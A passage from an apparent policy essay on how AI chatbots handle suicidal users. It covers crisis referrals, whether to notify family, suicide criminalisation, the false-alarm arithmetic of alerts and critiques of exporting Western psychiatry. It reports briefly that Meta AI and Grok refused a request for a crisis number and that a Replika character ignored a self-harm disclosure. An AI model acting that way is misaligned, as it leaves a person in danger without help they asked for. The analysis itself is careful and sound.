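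Since July 2026, China has required companion services to encourage users in extreme distress to seek help. Liao and colleagues found that American companion apps rarely referred users to a crisis service, and researchers could repeat the conversations from that study with Maoxiang and other Chinese companion apps. If the Chinese apps refer users far more often than Character.AI and Replika do, and more often than they did before the rules took effect, that would be stronger evidence that a model's country matters than any existing comparison between developers.

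## When sending someone to help, or telling others, does good or harm

Referring a user to help needs less justification than notifying someone else about them. A suicidal user can ignore a crisis line number, so the developer needs only a reasonable expectation that the number works and that whoever answers can help. Notifying someone reveals something the user may have told nobody else, so the operator should have good reason to believe that the user is in danger and that the person it contacts will make the user safer. In some homes and countries, that contact could instead get the user beaten or arrested.

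### Who there is to refer to

Most of the world has few mental health professionals. WHO's *Mental health atlas 2024* (2025) draws on data from 144 countries. *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*, from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, gives a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. In 2020 the median was about 1.4 in low-income countries and more than 60 in high-income countries, according to Statista's *Median number of mental health workers per 100,000 population worldwide* (2021), which reproduces WHO data. Poor countries also have much smaller health budgets and spend a smaller share of them on mental health, about 1.5% compared with 4.3% in rich countries, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Mental Health Atlas 2024*.

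OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At the same rate, a population of 100,000 would include 150 such people, or about 12 for every mental health worker in the median country and more than 100 for each one in a low-income country. The general population's rate may be different, but "see a professional" is plainly not practical advice in every country.

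A crisis line lets a few trained people serve a whole country. The United States replaced a ten-digit number with 988 in July 2022. China introduced 12356 as a single national number at the end of 2024 and told local authorities to connect their lines to it by May 2025. Neither number suits everyone who writes in the country's main language. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives its readers local numbers, including the government's 18111. A chatbot that inferred 12356 from Chinese characters could therefore send a user in Hong Kong to the wrong service. In countries with no crisis line, a model can only suggest a doctor, an emergency service or someone the user knows.

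There is fair evidence that crisis lines relieve distress, but only weak evidence that they prevent deaths. Gould and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis centres at the start and end of their calls, and found that callers became less suicidal during the call. Hopelessness and psychological pain continued to fall over the following weeks among those the researchers could reach again. But the study had no comparison group, and people tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. Hoffberg and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on crisis lines and found that most of it had a high risk of bias and measured only short-term results. This evidence is enough to justify an AI model giving someone a crisis line's number, but not ending the conversation afterwards.

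How the model makes the referral may matter as much as where it sends the user. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where a provider personally connects the patient with further care, was significantly more effective than an electronic referral. It's unclear whether a chatbot can make a warm handoff, but it could at least help the user write a first text to the crisis line and keep talking with them while they wait for an answer.

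### American numbers in London

In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, an article for the technology news site The Verge, Hart (2025) describes testing eleven chatbots while in London. Hart mentioned thoughts of self-harm and asked for the number of a crisis line. Only ChatGPT and Gemini gave correct local numbers at the first attempt.

Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek gave American helplines, though some added a few international numbers or asked for a location. Three apps marketed for mental health or similar purposes also gave American numbers. Meta AI refused to answer, but offered resources in Florida after Hart removed the mention of self-harm. Grok also refused, but gave a link to the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP). A Replika character ignored the disclosure and chatted about its own name.

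One message from one journalist isn't enough to rank the companies. But the request was about as easy as such requests get, since Hart stated the danger and asked for a number. DeepSeek's mistake also fits badly with the idea of a national norm, because a Chinese company's chatbot gave a user in London American numbers, as Claude did. More likely, it made the mistake because American numbers dominate English text about suicide.

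The chatbots generally gave suitable resources once they had Hart's location in Britain, which they could have checked before answering. Meta's and Anthropic's could identify it when asked. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford, told Hart that people in acute distress may not be able to sort out a wrong answer, and may give up or take it as further proof that things are hopeless.

Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland found the same problem in a more systematic test, in which they sent 29 chatbots increasingly alarming messages based on the Columbia scale. Twenty-three suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave phone numbers for another country, Scienceline reports. The university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* calls this the study's biggest problem.

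Some companies have since improved their referrals. Meta said it had fixed a technical fault, and its chatbot gave Hart local resources on a second try. Ash, a mental health app, added a pop-up with the correct British services, although the underlying model still recommended 988. Anthropic announced later in December 2025 that Claude's crisis banner uses a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries. *ChatGPT's Therapy Gone Wrong*, from rocanews, quotes OpenAI's stated rule in 2025, which was to refer Americans to 988, Britons to Samaritans and everyone else to an international directory. A directory is better than a foreign number, but a user in Nairobi still has to search it for a local helpline.

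A model can give a correct crisis number and still make an incomplete referral. *DistressBench* examined 200 conversations in which a model had recognised a crisis and then missed a step that clinicians wanted. In 77% the model named a crisis line or emergency service, and in 8% it offered nothing adequate to the danger. In about a fifth of the longer conversations, the model had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of its final reply. The benchmark assumes that users are in the United States, so it wouldn't catch the error that Hart found.

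### The case for telling the family

Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told only ChatGPT that she was suicidal, NPR reported. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told Hepburn in *AI and Mental Health* that the family learned of the conversations after Rottenberg's death because her best friend thought to look for them. Reiley points out that most therapists work under rules that limit confidentiality and that chatbots have no such rules. Futurism's *Matter of Life and Death* reports her view that ChatGPT helped her daughter build a "black box" that hid how ill she was.

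The argument for telling a user's family is strong when the family is kind. Many users, in China and elsewhere, live with parents, a spouse or adult children. The worst of a suicidal crisis often passes, and a relative at home can sit with the user and lock away anything dangerous long before a clinician could see them. Few people anywhere would dismiss the grievance of a mother in Chengdu who discovered that a company had known her child was in danger and told nobody.

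Respect for the user's privacy doesn't fully settle whether to tell their family. Someone in acute despair may be hiding it for a reason they would later reject, such as the belief that their family would be better off without them. If that belief is false, their family is best placed to correct it.

But family notification works only if the family has time to step in. IASP's *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2026) cites research in which people often acted less than ten minutes after deciding to attempt suicide. Few alert systems could help in that time. An alert could do more for users who talk about suicide over days or weeks.

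Families can also be part of the crisis. A severe conflict with someone in the previous two days was one of the strongest predictors of suicide in China's national study. If the conflict was with the emergency contact, a call could restart the argument.

### Arrest, police and hospital

In some countries, an alert could expose the user to prosecution. In September 2025, United for Global Mental Health's *How to Advocate for Suicide Decriminalisation* (2025) listed 24 countries where suicide and attempted suicide were crimes, including Nigeria, Bangladesh, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. Pakistan repealed its law in 2022, but a religious court struck down the repeal in May 2026, according to Dawn's *Shariat Court reverses move to decriminalise death by suicide* (2026). An appeal is pending.

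Adding Pakistan brings the total to 25. Lifeline International, a network of crisis lines, also counts 25, though its list may differ. It considers the law unclear in 27 more countries.

The longer trend is towards repeal. Singapore, Guyana, Ghana, Malaysia and India have decriminalised attempted suicide since 2020. Kenya's High Court ruled the country's law unconstitutional in January 2025, but parliament has yet to remove it. Nigeria's government backed reform in August 2026. A bill passed its second reading in the Senate that October, according to Tsan (2026), *Senate advances bill to decriminalise attempted suicide, seek treatment, support for survivors*. Attempted suicide remains a crime there until the bill becomes law.

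Where attempting suicide is a crime, the usual penalty is one to three years in prison, a fine or both. Many of these countries rarely prosecute, but the law can do harm without a trial. Survivors have described finding police at their hospital beds and being detained while still unwell, according to IASP. During the campaign to repeal Pakistan's law, psychiatrists there said it obliged hospitals to involve the police, according to *Criminalising suicide* in The News International. A family that knows this may hesitate to call an ambulance.

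Criminalising suicide doesn't appear to prevent it. One comparison that IASP cites found no consistent difference in suicide rates between 20 countries that punish attempts and 20 similar countries that do not. Another, of 171 countries, found higher rates where the law penalises suicide, though comparisons between countries can't prove that the laws cause suicides. IASP, which campaigns for repeal, found no study in which criminalisation had a protective effect.

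Calling the police can also go badly where suicide is legal. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crises that emergency intervention is often fraught, especially for minorities who face more police violence. Some avoid helplines because they fear being involuntarily admitted to a psychiatric hospital. The operators of 988 say they involve emergency services in fewer than 2% of calls, so most callers face less risk than they might fear. But callers can't know in advance whether emergency services will be involved in their case, and the fear alone may keep some from calling.

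The family's role in involuntary admission differs sharply between China and the United States. China's Mental Health Law, in force since 2013, allows a hospital to admit someone against their will only if they have a severe mental disorder and have harmed or endangered themselves or others. When the danger is only to the patient, Article 31 says the hospital may not admit them without the consent of their guardian, who for an adult is usually a spouse, parent or grown child. The guardian can also ask for the patient's discharge at any time.

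An operator that follows China's companion rules and calls a user's guardian may therefore be calling the one person who can authorise the user's confinement. The law provides for a second diagnosis only when the alleged danger is to others, which leaves patients confined as a danger to themselves in a weak position. A caring parent can also use this power to keep a frightened son or daughter out of hospital. In most American states, police or clinicians can start an emergency hold, often of up to 72 hours, and relatives cannot veto it.

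Many suicidal users in China probably have no severe disorder, so these powers shouldn't apply to them. But a doctor has to judge whether someone has a severe disorder, usually after relatives have brought the person in and given their account.

### How many alerts would be right

Suicidal planning is rare among chatbot users, so even a very good detector would raise many false alarms. The share of alerts that are correct is

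$$\text{correct share} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the proportion of users who are planning suicide, $s$ is the proportion of them the detector catches, and $f$ is the proportion of all other users it flags by mistake. The table takes 100,000 users, of whom 150 (OpenAI's 0.15%) are planning suicide, and a detector that catches 90% of those.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
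|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 135 | 999 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 135 | 100 | 57% |
| 0.015% | 135 | 15 | 90% |

In each row the detector misses 15 people. With 800 million weekly users, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about eight million mistaken alerts a week.

A detector whose alerts are correct only 12% of the time might be acceptable for referral. About a thousand people would see a crisis line's number without needing it, and most could scroll past. If the same detector were used to notify families, it would send false alarms to seven families for each one it rightly warned. For notification to do more good than harm, a correct alert would have to do more than seven times as much good as a false one does harm. It might if false alarms only caused awkward phone calls, but not if a fair number led to violence or a forced hospital stay. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a correct alert would only have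 to do about three-quarters as much good as a false one does harm. An operator should therefore set a much higher threshold for notification than for referral, even if one detector serves both.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be hard to reach. The best English model in the Lebanese helpline study wrongly flagged 14% of the calls that weren't high-risk. A detector for a general chatbot should do better, because high-risk callers are much harder to tell apart from other helpline callers than from people who want help with recipes, but its false-alarm rate would have to be more than a hundred times lower to reach 0.1%.

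A second check would help. Suppose the model asks every flagged user directly about suicide, and the answers confirm 90% of the correct alerts and 10% of the false ones. Starting from the first row of the table, 122 correct alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so 55% of alerts would be correct instead of 12%. But the system would miss 28 people in danger instead of 15, including some who lied because they guessed what would happen if they said yes.

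An operator shouldn't count every correct alert as a life saved, because a user can be at high risk and not die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz note that Robert Litman, who helped found the first American suicide prevention centre, estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If the same rate held for users planning suicide, four or five of the 135 in the table would die in that period. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* also describes the predictive power of any assessment as low. An alert may still help the other 130 or so, who are in serious distress and may attempt suicide and survive.

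This arithmetic also depends on users continuing to confide in the chatbot once they know it may tell someone. If a third of those planning suicide kept quiet, the detector would catch 90 of them instead of 135. The 50 who kept quiet would also miss the model's questions and referrals. Nobody seems to have measured how many users would keep quiet, and that number could determine whether mandatory notification saves lives on balance.

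### The alerts that exist

ChatGPT already alerts parents when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress. An optional setting, Trusted Contact, lets adult users name another adult they trust, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves. Trained staff then review the case before any notification is sent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*.

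ChatGPT's message to a trusted contact tells them only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encourages them to get in touch with the user. It includes no transcript, and either person can end the arrangement at any time, as heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* explains. OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour but concedes that an alert may not match the user's real situation, according to mHealthSpot's *ChatGPT introduces Trusted Contact feature to alert loved ones about self-harm discussions*.

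The human review in this design should reduce false alarms, and users are unlikely to choose a contact they fear. China's rules for companion services also have users register a contact, but they don't require the operator to warn the user first or have a person check the alert. But an optional feature protects only those who turn it on. People who have told nobody about their despair, for whom Reiley's argument is strongest, may be the least likely to name a contact.

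OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many alerts it sends, how many prove correct, or what the contacts do next. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether either kind of alert prevents harm.

### Three users

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to die because of what her father does when he drinks. If his account is linked to hers, an automatic alert goes to the man she is afraid of. Leaving the transcript out of the alert would help only a little, since he would demand to know what she had said. California's new law has an exception for such cases, but China's Article 13 does not.

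An exception for dangerous parents works only if the danger is known before anyone contacts them, so the model should first ask the teenager whether it would be safe for her parents to know. Some teenagers will say no only to avoid an awkward conversation. An operator that believes them can still refer them to a child helpline, a teacher or an aunt, but it can't take back an alert to a violent parent. If a teenager is in immediate danger, it is better to contact emergency services than a father who may be violent.

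Nigerian law punishes attempted suicide but not suicidal thoughts. An adult in Lagos who is suicidal but has not acted can therefore talk to a helpline, a doctor or a friend without admitting to a crime, and the model has no reason to bring up prison. Researchers cited by IASP worry that fear of arrest pushes some people towards more lethal methods, although nobody has tested this directly. If the user has already made an attempt, the model should still urge them to get medical care at once, because untreated injuries can kill and are a greater danger than prosecution.

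Notification is harder to defend in Lagos. If an operator called the police, they might treat the patient as a suspect. Even a discreet message to a friend would leave a written record that self-harm had come up. Trusted Contact is available in most countries, so OpenAI may already face this problem. The operator should at least contact only a person the user has chosen, and not mention any attempt in the message.

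The case for telling others is much stronger when the person in crisis is a farmer three hours from the nearest clinic. An appointment next month won't help tonight, and an ambulance or police car might not arrive in time. A crisis line can help if the phone has a signal. Relatives and neighbours can reach the farmer soonest, and they can take away anything dangerous and stay until morning.

The model should first try to get the farmer to call one of those people, while keeping the conversation going. If the farmer clearly intends to die and refuses to call, or stops answering, the operator has good grounds to contact a relative who isn't part of the trouble. The operator would have to act quickly, because an hour's review could use up most of the time a neighbour has to help.

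## The charge that global mental health imposes Western psychiatry

When a chatbot tells a tired student in Lagos that the cause might be depression, it repeats an explanation that psychiatrists developed mostly in Europe and North America. Doctors and aid workers spread that explanation long before chatbots existed, and some psychiatrists, anthropologists and former patients accuse them of imperialism for doing so.

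"Global mental health" is the usual name for the research and programmes that try to extend mental health care to poorer countries. Supporters start from what they call the treatment gap. WHO's Mental Health Gap Action Programme, which began in 2008, cited a survey in which about 80% of people with serious disorders in less developed countries had gone untreated for a year, compared with 35% to 50% in developed countries. Critics doubt that all these people have the disorders in question, or need the treatment. Their charge, assembled from several writers, runs like this:

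1. Western psychiatrists made the diagnostic categories.
2. Nobody has shown that the categories are valid elsewhere.
3. Spreading them displaces local ways of understanding distress and coping with it.
4. They turn social and political harms into illnesses of individuals.
5. Institutions in rich countries have the power to spread them, and the people who receive them have little power to refuse.
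6. So spreading them is a form of imperialism.

The London psychiatrist Derek Summerfield puts it most bluntly. Summerfield (2012), in *Afterword*, calls global mental health workers "the new missionaries".

Premise 1 proves little by itself, since the germ theory of disease also came from Europe and holds everywhere. The conclusion could be true even if some of the premises were false, because a charity can impose a valid diagnosis on people who never asked for one.

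### The category fallacy

In 1977 the American psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman called the problem behind premise 2 the "category fallacy". A researcher commits it by taking a diagnosis from one culture, applying it in another, and treating the cases that turn up as proof that the diagnosis is valid there.

Neurasthenia, or "weakness of the nerves", was still a common diagnosis in China after American psychiatrists had dropped it. It covers tiredness, headaches, poor sleep and irritability. If a Chinese psychiatrist had taken a neurasthenia checklist to Chicago in 1980, plenty of Americans would have qualified, and two interviewers might have agreed on every case. That agreement would make the checklist reliable, but it would not be enough to make it valid. The diagnosis would also have to identify something these people really had in common, such as the cause of their trouble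 or what would help.

Summerfield (2008), in *How scientifically valid is the knowledge base of global mental health?*, argues that most research establishes reliability but not validity. The paper cites a review of 183 studies of refugees' mental health, four-fifths of which relied entirely on measures developed with Western populations.

Kleinman's *Neurasthenia and depression* (1982) describes 100 outpatients with neurasthenia in the Chinese province of Hunan, 87 of whom met the new American criteria for major depression. Kleinman judged that 70% of those with depression improved substantially on antidepressants, but far fewer felt that their social difficulties had eased. For three-quarters of the patients, the social side of the illness mainly concerned work.

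Both sides can use these results. Many Chinese patients fit the description of depression and got better on the drugs, which suggests that depression is not only an American idea, although a placebo effect or the passing of time may explain some of the improvement. But treatment did less for the patients' lives than it should have if depression fully explained their illness. Kleinman concluded that neurasthenia was best understood as an experience of illness shaped by culture, related in some cases to depression or another disease and in others to an accepted way of expressing distress.

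Neurasthenia, supposedly China's local alternative to depression, was itself an earlier American export. According to Huang's *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia*, the American physician George Beard coined the term in 1869. It reached China in the early twentieth century, most likely through Japan, and may have caught on because it resembled *xu*, the idea of deficiency in traditional Chinese medicine.

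The broadest evidence on premise 2 comes from *How is depression experienced around the world?* (Haroz, Ritchey and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed 138 qualitative studies covering 77 nationalities or ethnic groups and listed the features of depression that people described most often. Seven of the top 15 are criteria for depression in the American diagnostic manual. Many of the other common features appear in the manual only as associated features, so standard questionnaires leave them out. Two of the official criteria, poor concentration and agitated or slowed movement, rarely came up.

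So the American criteria overlap with what people describe elsewhere but summarize it poorly. The review can't show that depression is one condition everywhere, because it drew on a search for studies of depression, and a search for studies of neurasthenia would have found neurasthenia in the same way.

A study in two Bangladeshi villages shows both overlap and differences between local and psychiatric accounts of depression. Selim (2010), in *Cultural Dimensions of Depression in Bangladesh*, described a depressed person to villagers and asked what was wrong. Hardly anyone recognised *bishonnota*, the literal translation of "depression" that an earlier survey had used. The villagers called the condition *chinta rog*, or worry illness, spoke of bodily symptoms and linked it to poverty. When asked further, they also mentioned sadness. A survey that used only *bishonnota* would have confused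 people who could describe the condition in their own words.

Researchers can build better questionnaires. Haroz, Bass and colleagues (2017), in *Development and cross-cultural testing of the International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)*, built one from symptoms reported around the world and tested it on 147 clinic patients in Myanmar. It helped predict who was struggling with daily tasks, even after the researchers accounted for scores on a standard Western questionnaire. But a worldwide list isn't tailored to any one place, and when the researchers checked the wording with 60 patients, 15 found "feeling weakness in your heart" hard to understand.

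The two sides are closer on premise 2 than their language suggests. Summerfield accepts that research on severe disorders such as psychosis is "on firmer ground", and that a small group of severely impaired people do fit the disease model of depression. Vikram Patel, the Indian psychiatrist who is probably the best-known advocate of global mental health, makes the case for the field in *Why mental health matters to global health* (2014). Yet Mills (2023) points out in *Strategic universality in the making of global guidelines for mental health* that Patel listed the universal validity of the common diagnoses as a continuing concern that same year. The 2018 Lancet Commission on global mental health, which Patel helped to lead, moved away from sharp categories and treated mental health as a continuum. It still called mental health a "universal human attribute", but that doesn't require people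 everywhere to classify despair in the same way.

### When a diagnosis arrives

The journalist Ethan Watters made premise 3 famous with his book *Crazy Like Us*. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* sums up the worry as a loss of "psychiatric biodiversity," in which other ways of being ill and of responding to illness disappear as one set of illnesses spreads.

Watters's strongest case is anorexia in Hong Kong. The psychiatrist Sing Lee had studied a few women there who starved themselves without fearing fatness. After a schoolgirl died in 1994, newspapers explained her death with Western accounts of anorexia, and awareness campaigns followed. Watters (2010) reports in *The Americanization of Mental Illness* that Lee had been seeing two or three anorexic patients a year, but by the end of the decade he was seeing that many new ones each month. By 2007, about 90% of Lee's anorexic patients said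 they feared fatness.

Publicity also brings hidden cases to clinics, and dieting may have been spreading for other reasons, so the rise in numbers is weaker evidence than it seems. Those explanations account less well for the change in what patients said, which suggests that a published description of an illness can change the form it takes, although women in Hong Kong had starved themselves before the description arrived.

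Two of Watters's other cases concern the help people were offered more than their symptoms. After the 2004 tsunami, many foreign trauma counsellors went to Sri Lanka expecting to find post-traumatic stress. In Watters's account, many survivors saw the damage in their broken ties to family and community, and few of the counsellors knew enough about the country to notice. In Japan, the usual word for depression meant a rare and severe illness until a drug company began promoting its antidepressant around 2000. The company's advertising called depression a "cold of the soul", which made it sound common and easy to treat.

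Summerfield adds an example from Latvia, based on work by the anthropologist Vieda Skultans. Patients there used to complain of *nervi*, or nerves, which invited the doctor to listen to a life story that often included criticism of society. Drug companies then ran conferences on depression for doctors, who taught the new word to their patients. Patients began to hold themselves responsible for their circumstances just as the Soviet collapse was taking these out of their control.

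These case studies were chosen because they are striking, and no one has counted how often a new diagnosis replaces an old understanding. The people who adopt the diagnosis also have their reasons. Huang describes leading Chinese psychiatrists who had been cut off from Western colleagues for three decades and were keen to catch up. They read Kleinman's Hunan study as evidence that China had been misdiagnosing depression, and drug companies encouraged the change. Two of Kleinman's own Chinese collaborators attacked the study in 1993 for confusing the personal with the social, and dismissed medical anthropology as "scratching outside the boot". Kleinman, an American, was defending the local diagnosis against Chinese doctors who wanted the American one.

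The local care that a diagnosis displaces may not be worth keeping, either. Mills and Fernando (2014), in *Globalising Mental Health or Pathologising the Global South?*, side firmly with the critics and object to India's increasing restrictions on traditional healing. They cite an old WHO study in which people with schizophrenia did better in India and Nigeria than in the West, though they admit its methods were poor. But they warn against idealising local care, because some religious healing centres hold people in abusive conditions.

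### Debt, exile and antidepressants

Premise 4 is most persuasive when the person can name the cause of their distress but the helper treats something else. Afghan refugees in Australia used the Dari word *mualagh*, a feeling of floating in uncertainty, to describe waiting in camps to learn whether they could stay. In 2005 two organisations set up a programme called "No More Mualagh". According to Summerfield, it taught the refugees about depression and the safe use of antidepressants, when they presumably wanted permission to stay.

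Summerfield makes the same complaint about an article in *The Lancet* that called for more mental health services in response to suicides among indebted Indian farmers. There is good evidence that circumstances matter in such cases. A meta-analysis of 56 studies, with 67,294 participants, found that refugees' mental health depended most on their living conditions after they fled.

A social cause doesn't make treatment pointless, though. Somebody whose leg the police have broken needs a plaster cast as well as a lawyer. The danger is that officials will fund treatment because it is cheaper than addressing the social cause. *Toward a New Architecture for Global Mental Health* (2014), which tries to mediate between the two camps, similarly argues that recasting a complex social problem as a shortage of services can suit those who benefit from leaving the problem alone.

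A diagnosis can also help people blame an employer or a government for their suffering. In 2000 Japan's Supreme Court found that overwork had caused a young employee's depression and held his employer, the advertising company Dentsu, liable for his suicide. Without the diagnosis, his family would have found it harder to connect his working hours with his death. Huang reports that "political depression" became a popular phrase online in China during the pandemic. People used it for the helplessness they felt under the zero-Covid policy, borrowing a psychiatric term to say that the cause was political.

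Kleinman once thought that neurasthenia served this purpose. Many of the Hunan patients had lived through torture, public humiliation or forced separation from their families during the Cultural Revolution, and Kleinman came to see their dizziness and exhaustion as silent criticism in a country where open criticism was dangerous. Kleinman later worried that this history would disappear along with the diagnosis, but some of it apparently carried over into the new diagnosis.

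So premise 4 is true of some programmes and false as a claim about diagnosis in general.

### Counsellors on a bench in Harare

Defenders of global mental health respond to premises 2 and 3 on practical grounds, arguing that adapted care works. Their best-known example is the Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe. *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises* notes that it began in response to state violence that had left many people in the area without homes or livelihoods. *Problem-solving therapy for depression and common mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Chibanda, Mesu and colleagues, 2011) describes the pilot, in which women with no clinical background trained for eight days, then counselled patients on benches outside their local clinics.

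The method, problem-solving therapy, is Western in origin. The counsellor helps the patient list their problems, choose one and plan a manageable step. But the programme uses the Shona term *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", for one of the local conditions that Summerfield says the Western diagnosis of depression fails to capture, and patients can work on practical problems such as an unpaid debt.

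*Effect of a Primary Care-Based Psychological Intervention* (2016) tested the programme by randomly assigning 24 clinics in Harare to offer either the bench or an improved version of usual care. It enrolled 573 patients who had scored at least 9 out of 14 on a questionnaire developed in Shona. Six months later, the average score was 3.81 in the bench group and 8.90 in the comparison group. Symptoms of depression remained in 13.7% of the bench group and 49.9% of the comparison group, or about one fewer person with symptoms for every three treated. A later analysis found a similar benefit among patients who had reported suicidal thoughts.

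In the Healthy Activity Program in Goa, India, lay counsellors used six to eight sessions to help people with depression return to activities they found rewarding or useful. Patel, Weobong and colleagues tested it at ten health centres on 495 adults with moderately severe or severe depression (*The Healthy Activity Program (HAP), a lay counsellor-delivered brief psychological treatment*, 2017). After three months, 64% of those who had counselling were in remission, compared with 39% of those who had only enhanced usual care.

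These effects are large, but patients rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had received counselling, which can make a treatment look more effective than it is. Later results are less impressive. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* (2025) lists a 2023 trial of the Friendship Bench among Zimbabweans with HIV that found no improvement in depression or local symptoms of distress after a year. It also reports that the benefit in Goa lasted 12 months for depression but not clearly for suicidal behaviour or disability. Neither trial was large enough to show whether counselling prevents deaths.

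The trials don't validate the American definition of depression. The Harare team selected patients with a local questionnaire, and their results would look the same if *kufungisisa* and depression were different conditions that both respond to talking through one's problems. The trials do count against Summerfield's stronger claim that methods based on Western categories "cannot work". They also support the critics on one point, since both teams spent years adapting the treatment before testing it. According to *Evaluating implementation research outcomes for a task-sharing mental health intervention*, all seven studies that met its criteria took place in Zimbabwe, so it is still unclear how well the bench would work elsewhere.

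### Who asked for it

The institutional evidence for premise 5 is strong. MHI's *Contesting Global Mental Health* (2024), an Indian critique, complains that the same people, from elite American and British universities, journals and funders, have dominated the field since 2007. Mills interviewed nine of the 21 experts who had drawn up WHO's treatment guidelines for poorer countries. The field presented a consensus in public, but the experts privately disagreed about how universal the diagnoses are, and Mills found that they had put off such complications so that countries could act. Most medical guidelines come about this way, and it doesn't make these ones wrong. But a health worker in a village clinic sees only the agreed text and can't tell which parts the experts doubted.

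The charge is harder to sustain against particular programmes. A Zimbabwean psychiatrist led the Friendship Bench, and an Indian organisation, Sangath, ran the Goa trial with the state government, according to LSHTM's *Call for roll-out of lay counselling to tackle harmful drinking and depression*. Foreign universities took part in both. To call this imperialism, a critic would have to claim that these local clinicians had unknowingly absorbed a foreign outlook, which is itself rather condescending.

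Summerfield makes a more careful argument about consent, that people can properly agree to psychiatric help only if its terms aren't alien to the way they see the world. This can't be right as stated, because a patient can consent to a malaria test without believing in parasites. The argument is convincing in a weaker form, which requires helpers to say what they think the trouble is, ask whether the person sees it that way, and accept a refusal.

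Leaving depression untreated also harms people. In the Harare trial's comparison group, half the patients still had symptoms of depression after six months, even though they received better care than usual. Kleinman, who did much to make psychiatrists question whether their categories apply abroad, warned in 1999 that underdiagnosis of depression might be China's more pressing problem, because depression is treatable.

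Governments can also exploit respect for culture. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian states including China asked the world to bear in mind their "historical, cultural and religious backgrounds" when discussing human rights. A state that wanted to ignore despair in its factories or prisons could similarly call depression a foreign idea. Some supposedly local practices also come from colonial rule. The laws against attempted suicide in Nigeria, Bangladesh and Uganda descend from British penal codes, so campaigning to abolish them is hardly an attack on indigenous tradition.

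### False, incomplete or imposed

Much of the dispute arises because people treat three complaints about Western psychiatry's categories as one: that the categories are false, that they are incomplete, and that outsiders imposed them without consent.

The complaint that Western psychiatric categories are false mostly fails. It is weak for psychosis, as Summerfield concedes. It is stronger for depression, because committees drew the boundaries of that diagnosis and could have drawn them elsewhere. But a category with arbitrary boundaries can still identify people who suffer in similar ways and benefit from similar treatment, as the Hunan patients suggest.

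Critics are right that Western diagnostic categories are incomplete. Haroz and colleagues found that standard questionnaires miss much of what people around the world describe, and the villagers in Bangladesh didn't know the official word at all. These gaps are a reason to improve the list of symptoms and the questions, but not to withhold care in the meantime.

Whether anyone imposed the categories has to be judged case by case. The charge is fair for the refugees in Australia and many of the tsunami survivors in Sri Lanka. It partly fits Japan and Latvia, where drug companies persuaded people but didn't force them. It fits Chinese psychiatry and the Friendship Bench badly. This complaint is also independent of the other two. Even if every Afghan refugee's diagnosis had been correct, the programme would still have addressed a problem they hadn't raised.

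### The same charge against chatbots

Most of this debate is older than chatbots, but researchers who study language models have raised similar concerns. One is that good clinical data are scarce in many languages other than English. A model's training text may therefore include thousands of descriptions of depression by American patients and hardly any of *chinta rog*.

Another concern is that a model will give people in one country crisis advice written for another. The clearest example is Hart's test in London, in which several chatbots offered American helplines. The study of cited sources found a subtler example, in which answers in Spanish often relied on translated American government pages. Fluent Spanish can hide where the advice came from, whereas people in Sri Lanka could at least see that a foreign counsellor was foreign.

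The third concern is the loss of local idioms. Sakai and colleagues found that models described depression in much the same way whether they answered in English, Chinese, Hindi or Japanese. If millions of people learn from a chatbot what to call their distress, what happened to the word *nervi* in Latvia could happen to many such words at once. To test this prediction, researchers would have to follow how people describe their troubles over years of chatbot use, and nobody seems to have done so.

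Consent also works differently with chatbots. The user starts the conversation, whereas outsiders bring depression education into a refugee camp. The user can also tell the model that it has misunderstood, which the Afghans couldn't do with a fact sheet. But the user doesn't choose the model's assumptions and usually can't see them, and someone in acute despair is poorly placed to argue.

### Chinese models abroad

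A clinic in Nairobi could download a Chinese model and build a counselling service on it without sending anything to an American company. The service might still reflect Western psychiatry, because the model may carry American assumptions. DeepSeek's models had trouble matching Chinese values in Luther and Brown's survey, and its chatbot was among those that offered Hart American helplines.

A Chinese model used abroad might import Chinese assumptions too. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were politically cautious even about some requests concerning a foreign democracy, and part of that caution probably remains in downloaded copies. If it extends to conversations about distress, a user in Nairobi who blames the government for their despair might get breathing exercises. That would be as good an example of premise 4 as any in Summerfield, but no one has tested whether it happens.

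As a complaint about power, the charge is weaker against a downloadable model, because the clinic can retrain it on local conversations, replace its instructions and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. The Hangzhou hotline study suggests that retraining can be inexpensive, since a few hundred local calls were enough to train a small model well. A clinic that rents a closed American model can change the instructions but depends on the company for nearly everything else. Meta's downloadable Llama models offer the same advantage as Chinese ones, so the advantage comes from openness rather than country of origin.

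However, only whoever runs the service can change the model, and a poor clinic may lack the staff to do so. If the clinic installs the model unchanged, its patients get a foreign account of their distress that nobody local has checked, without the safeguards that the developer's own app might have added.

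## Whether a universal baseline can be defended

A clinic in Nairobi that installs a foreign model should change some of the model's crisis behaviors, starting with the phone numbers it gives. A universal baseline would be the set of behaviors the clinic should keep because it owes them to every user. There is a good case for a small baseline, though it would concern what the model does more than how it words its replies.

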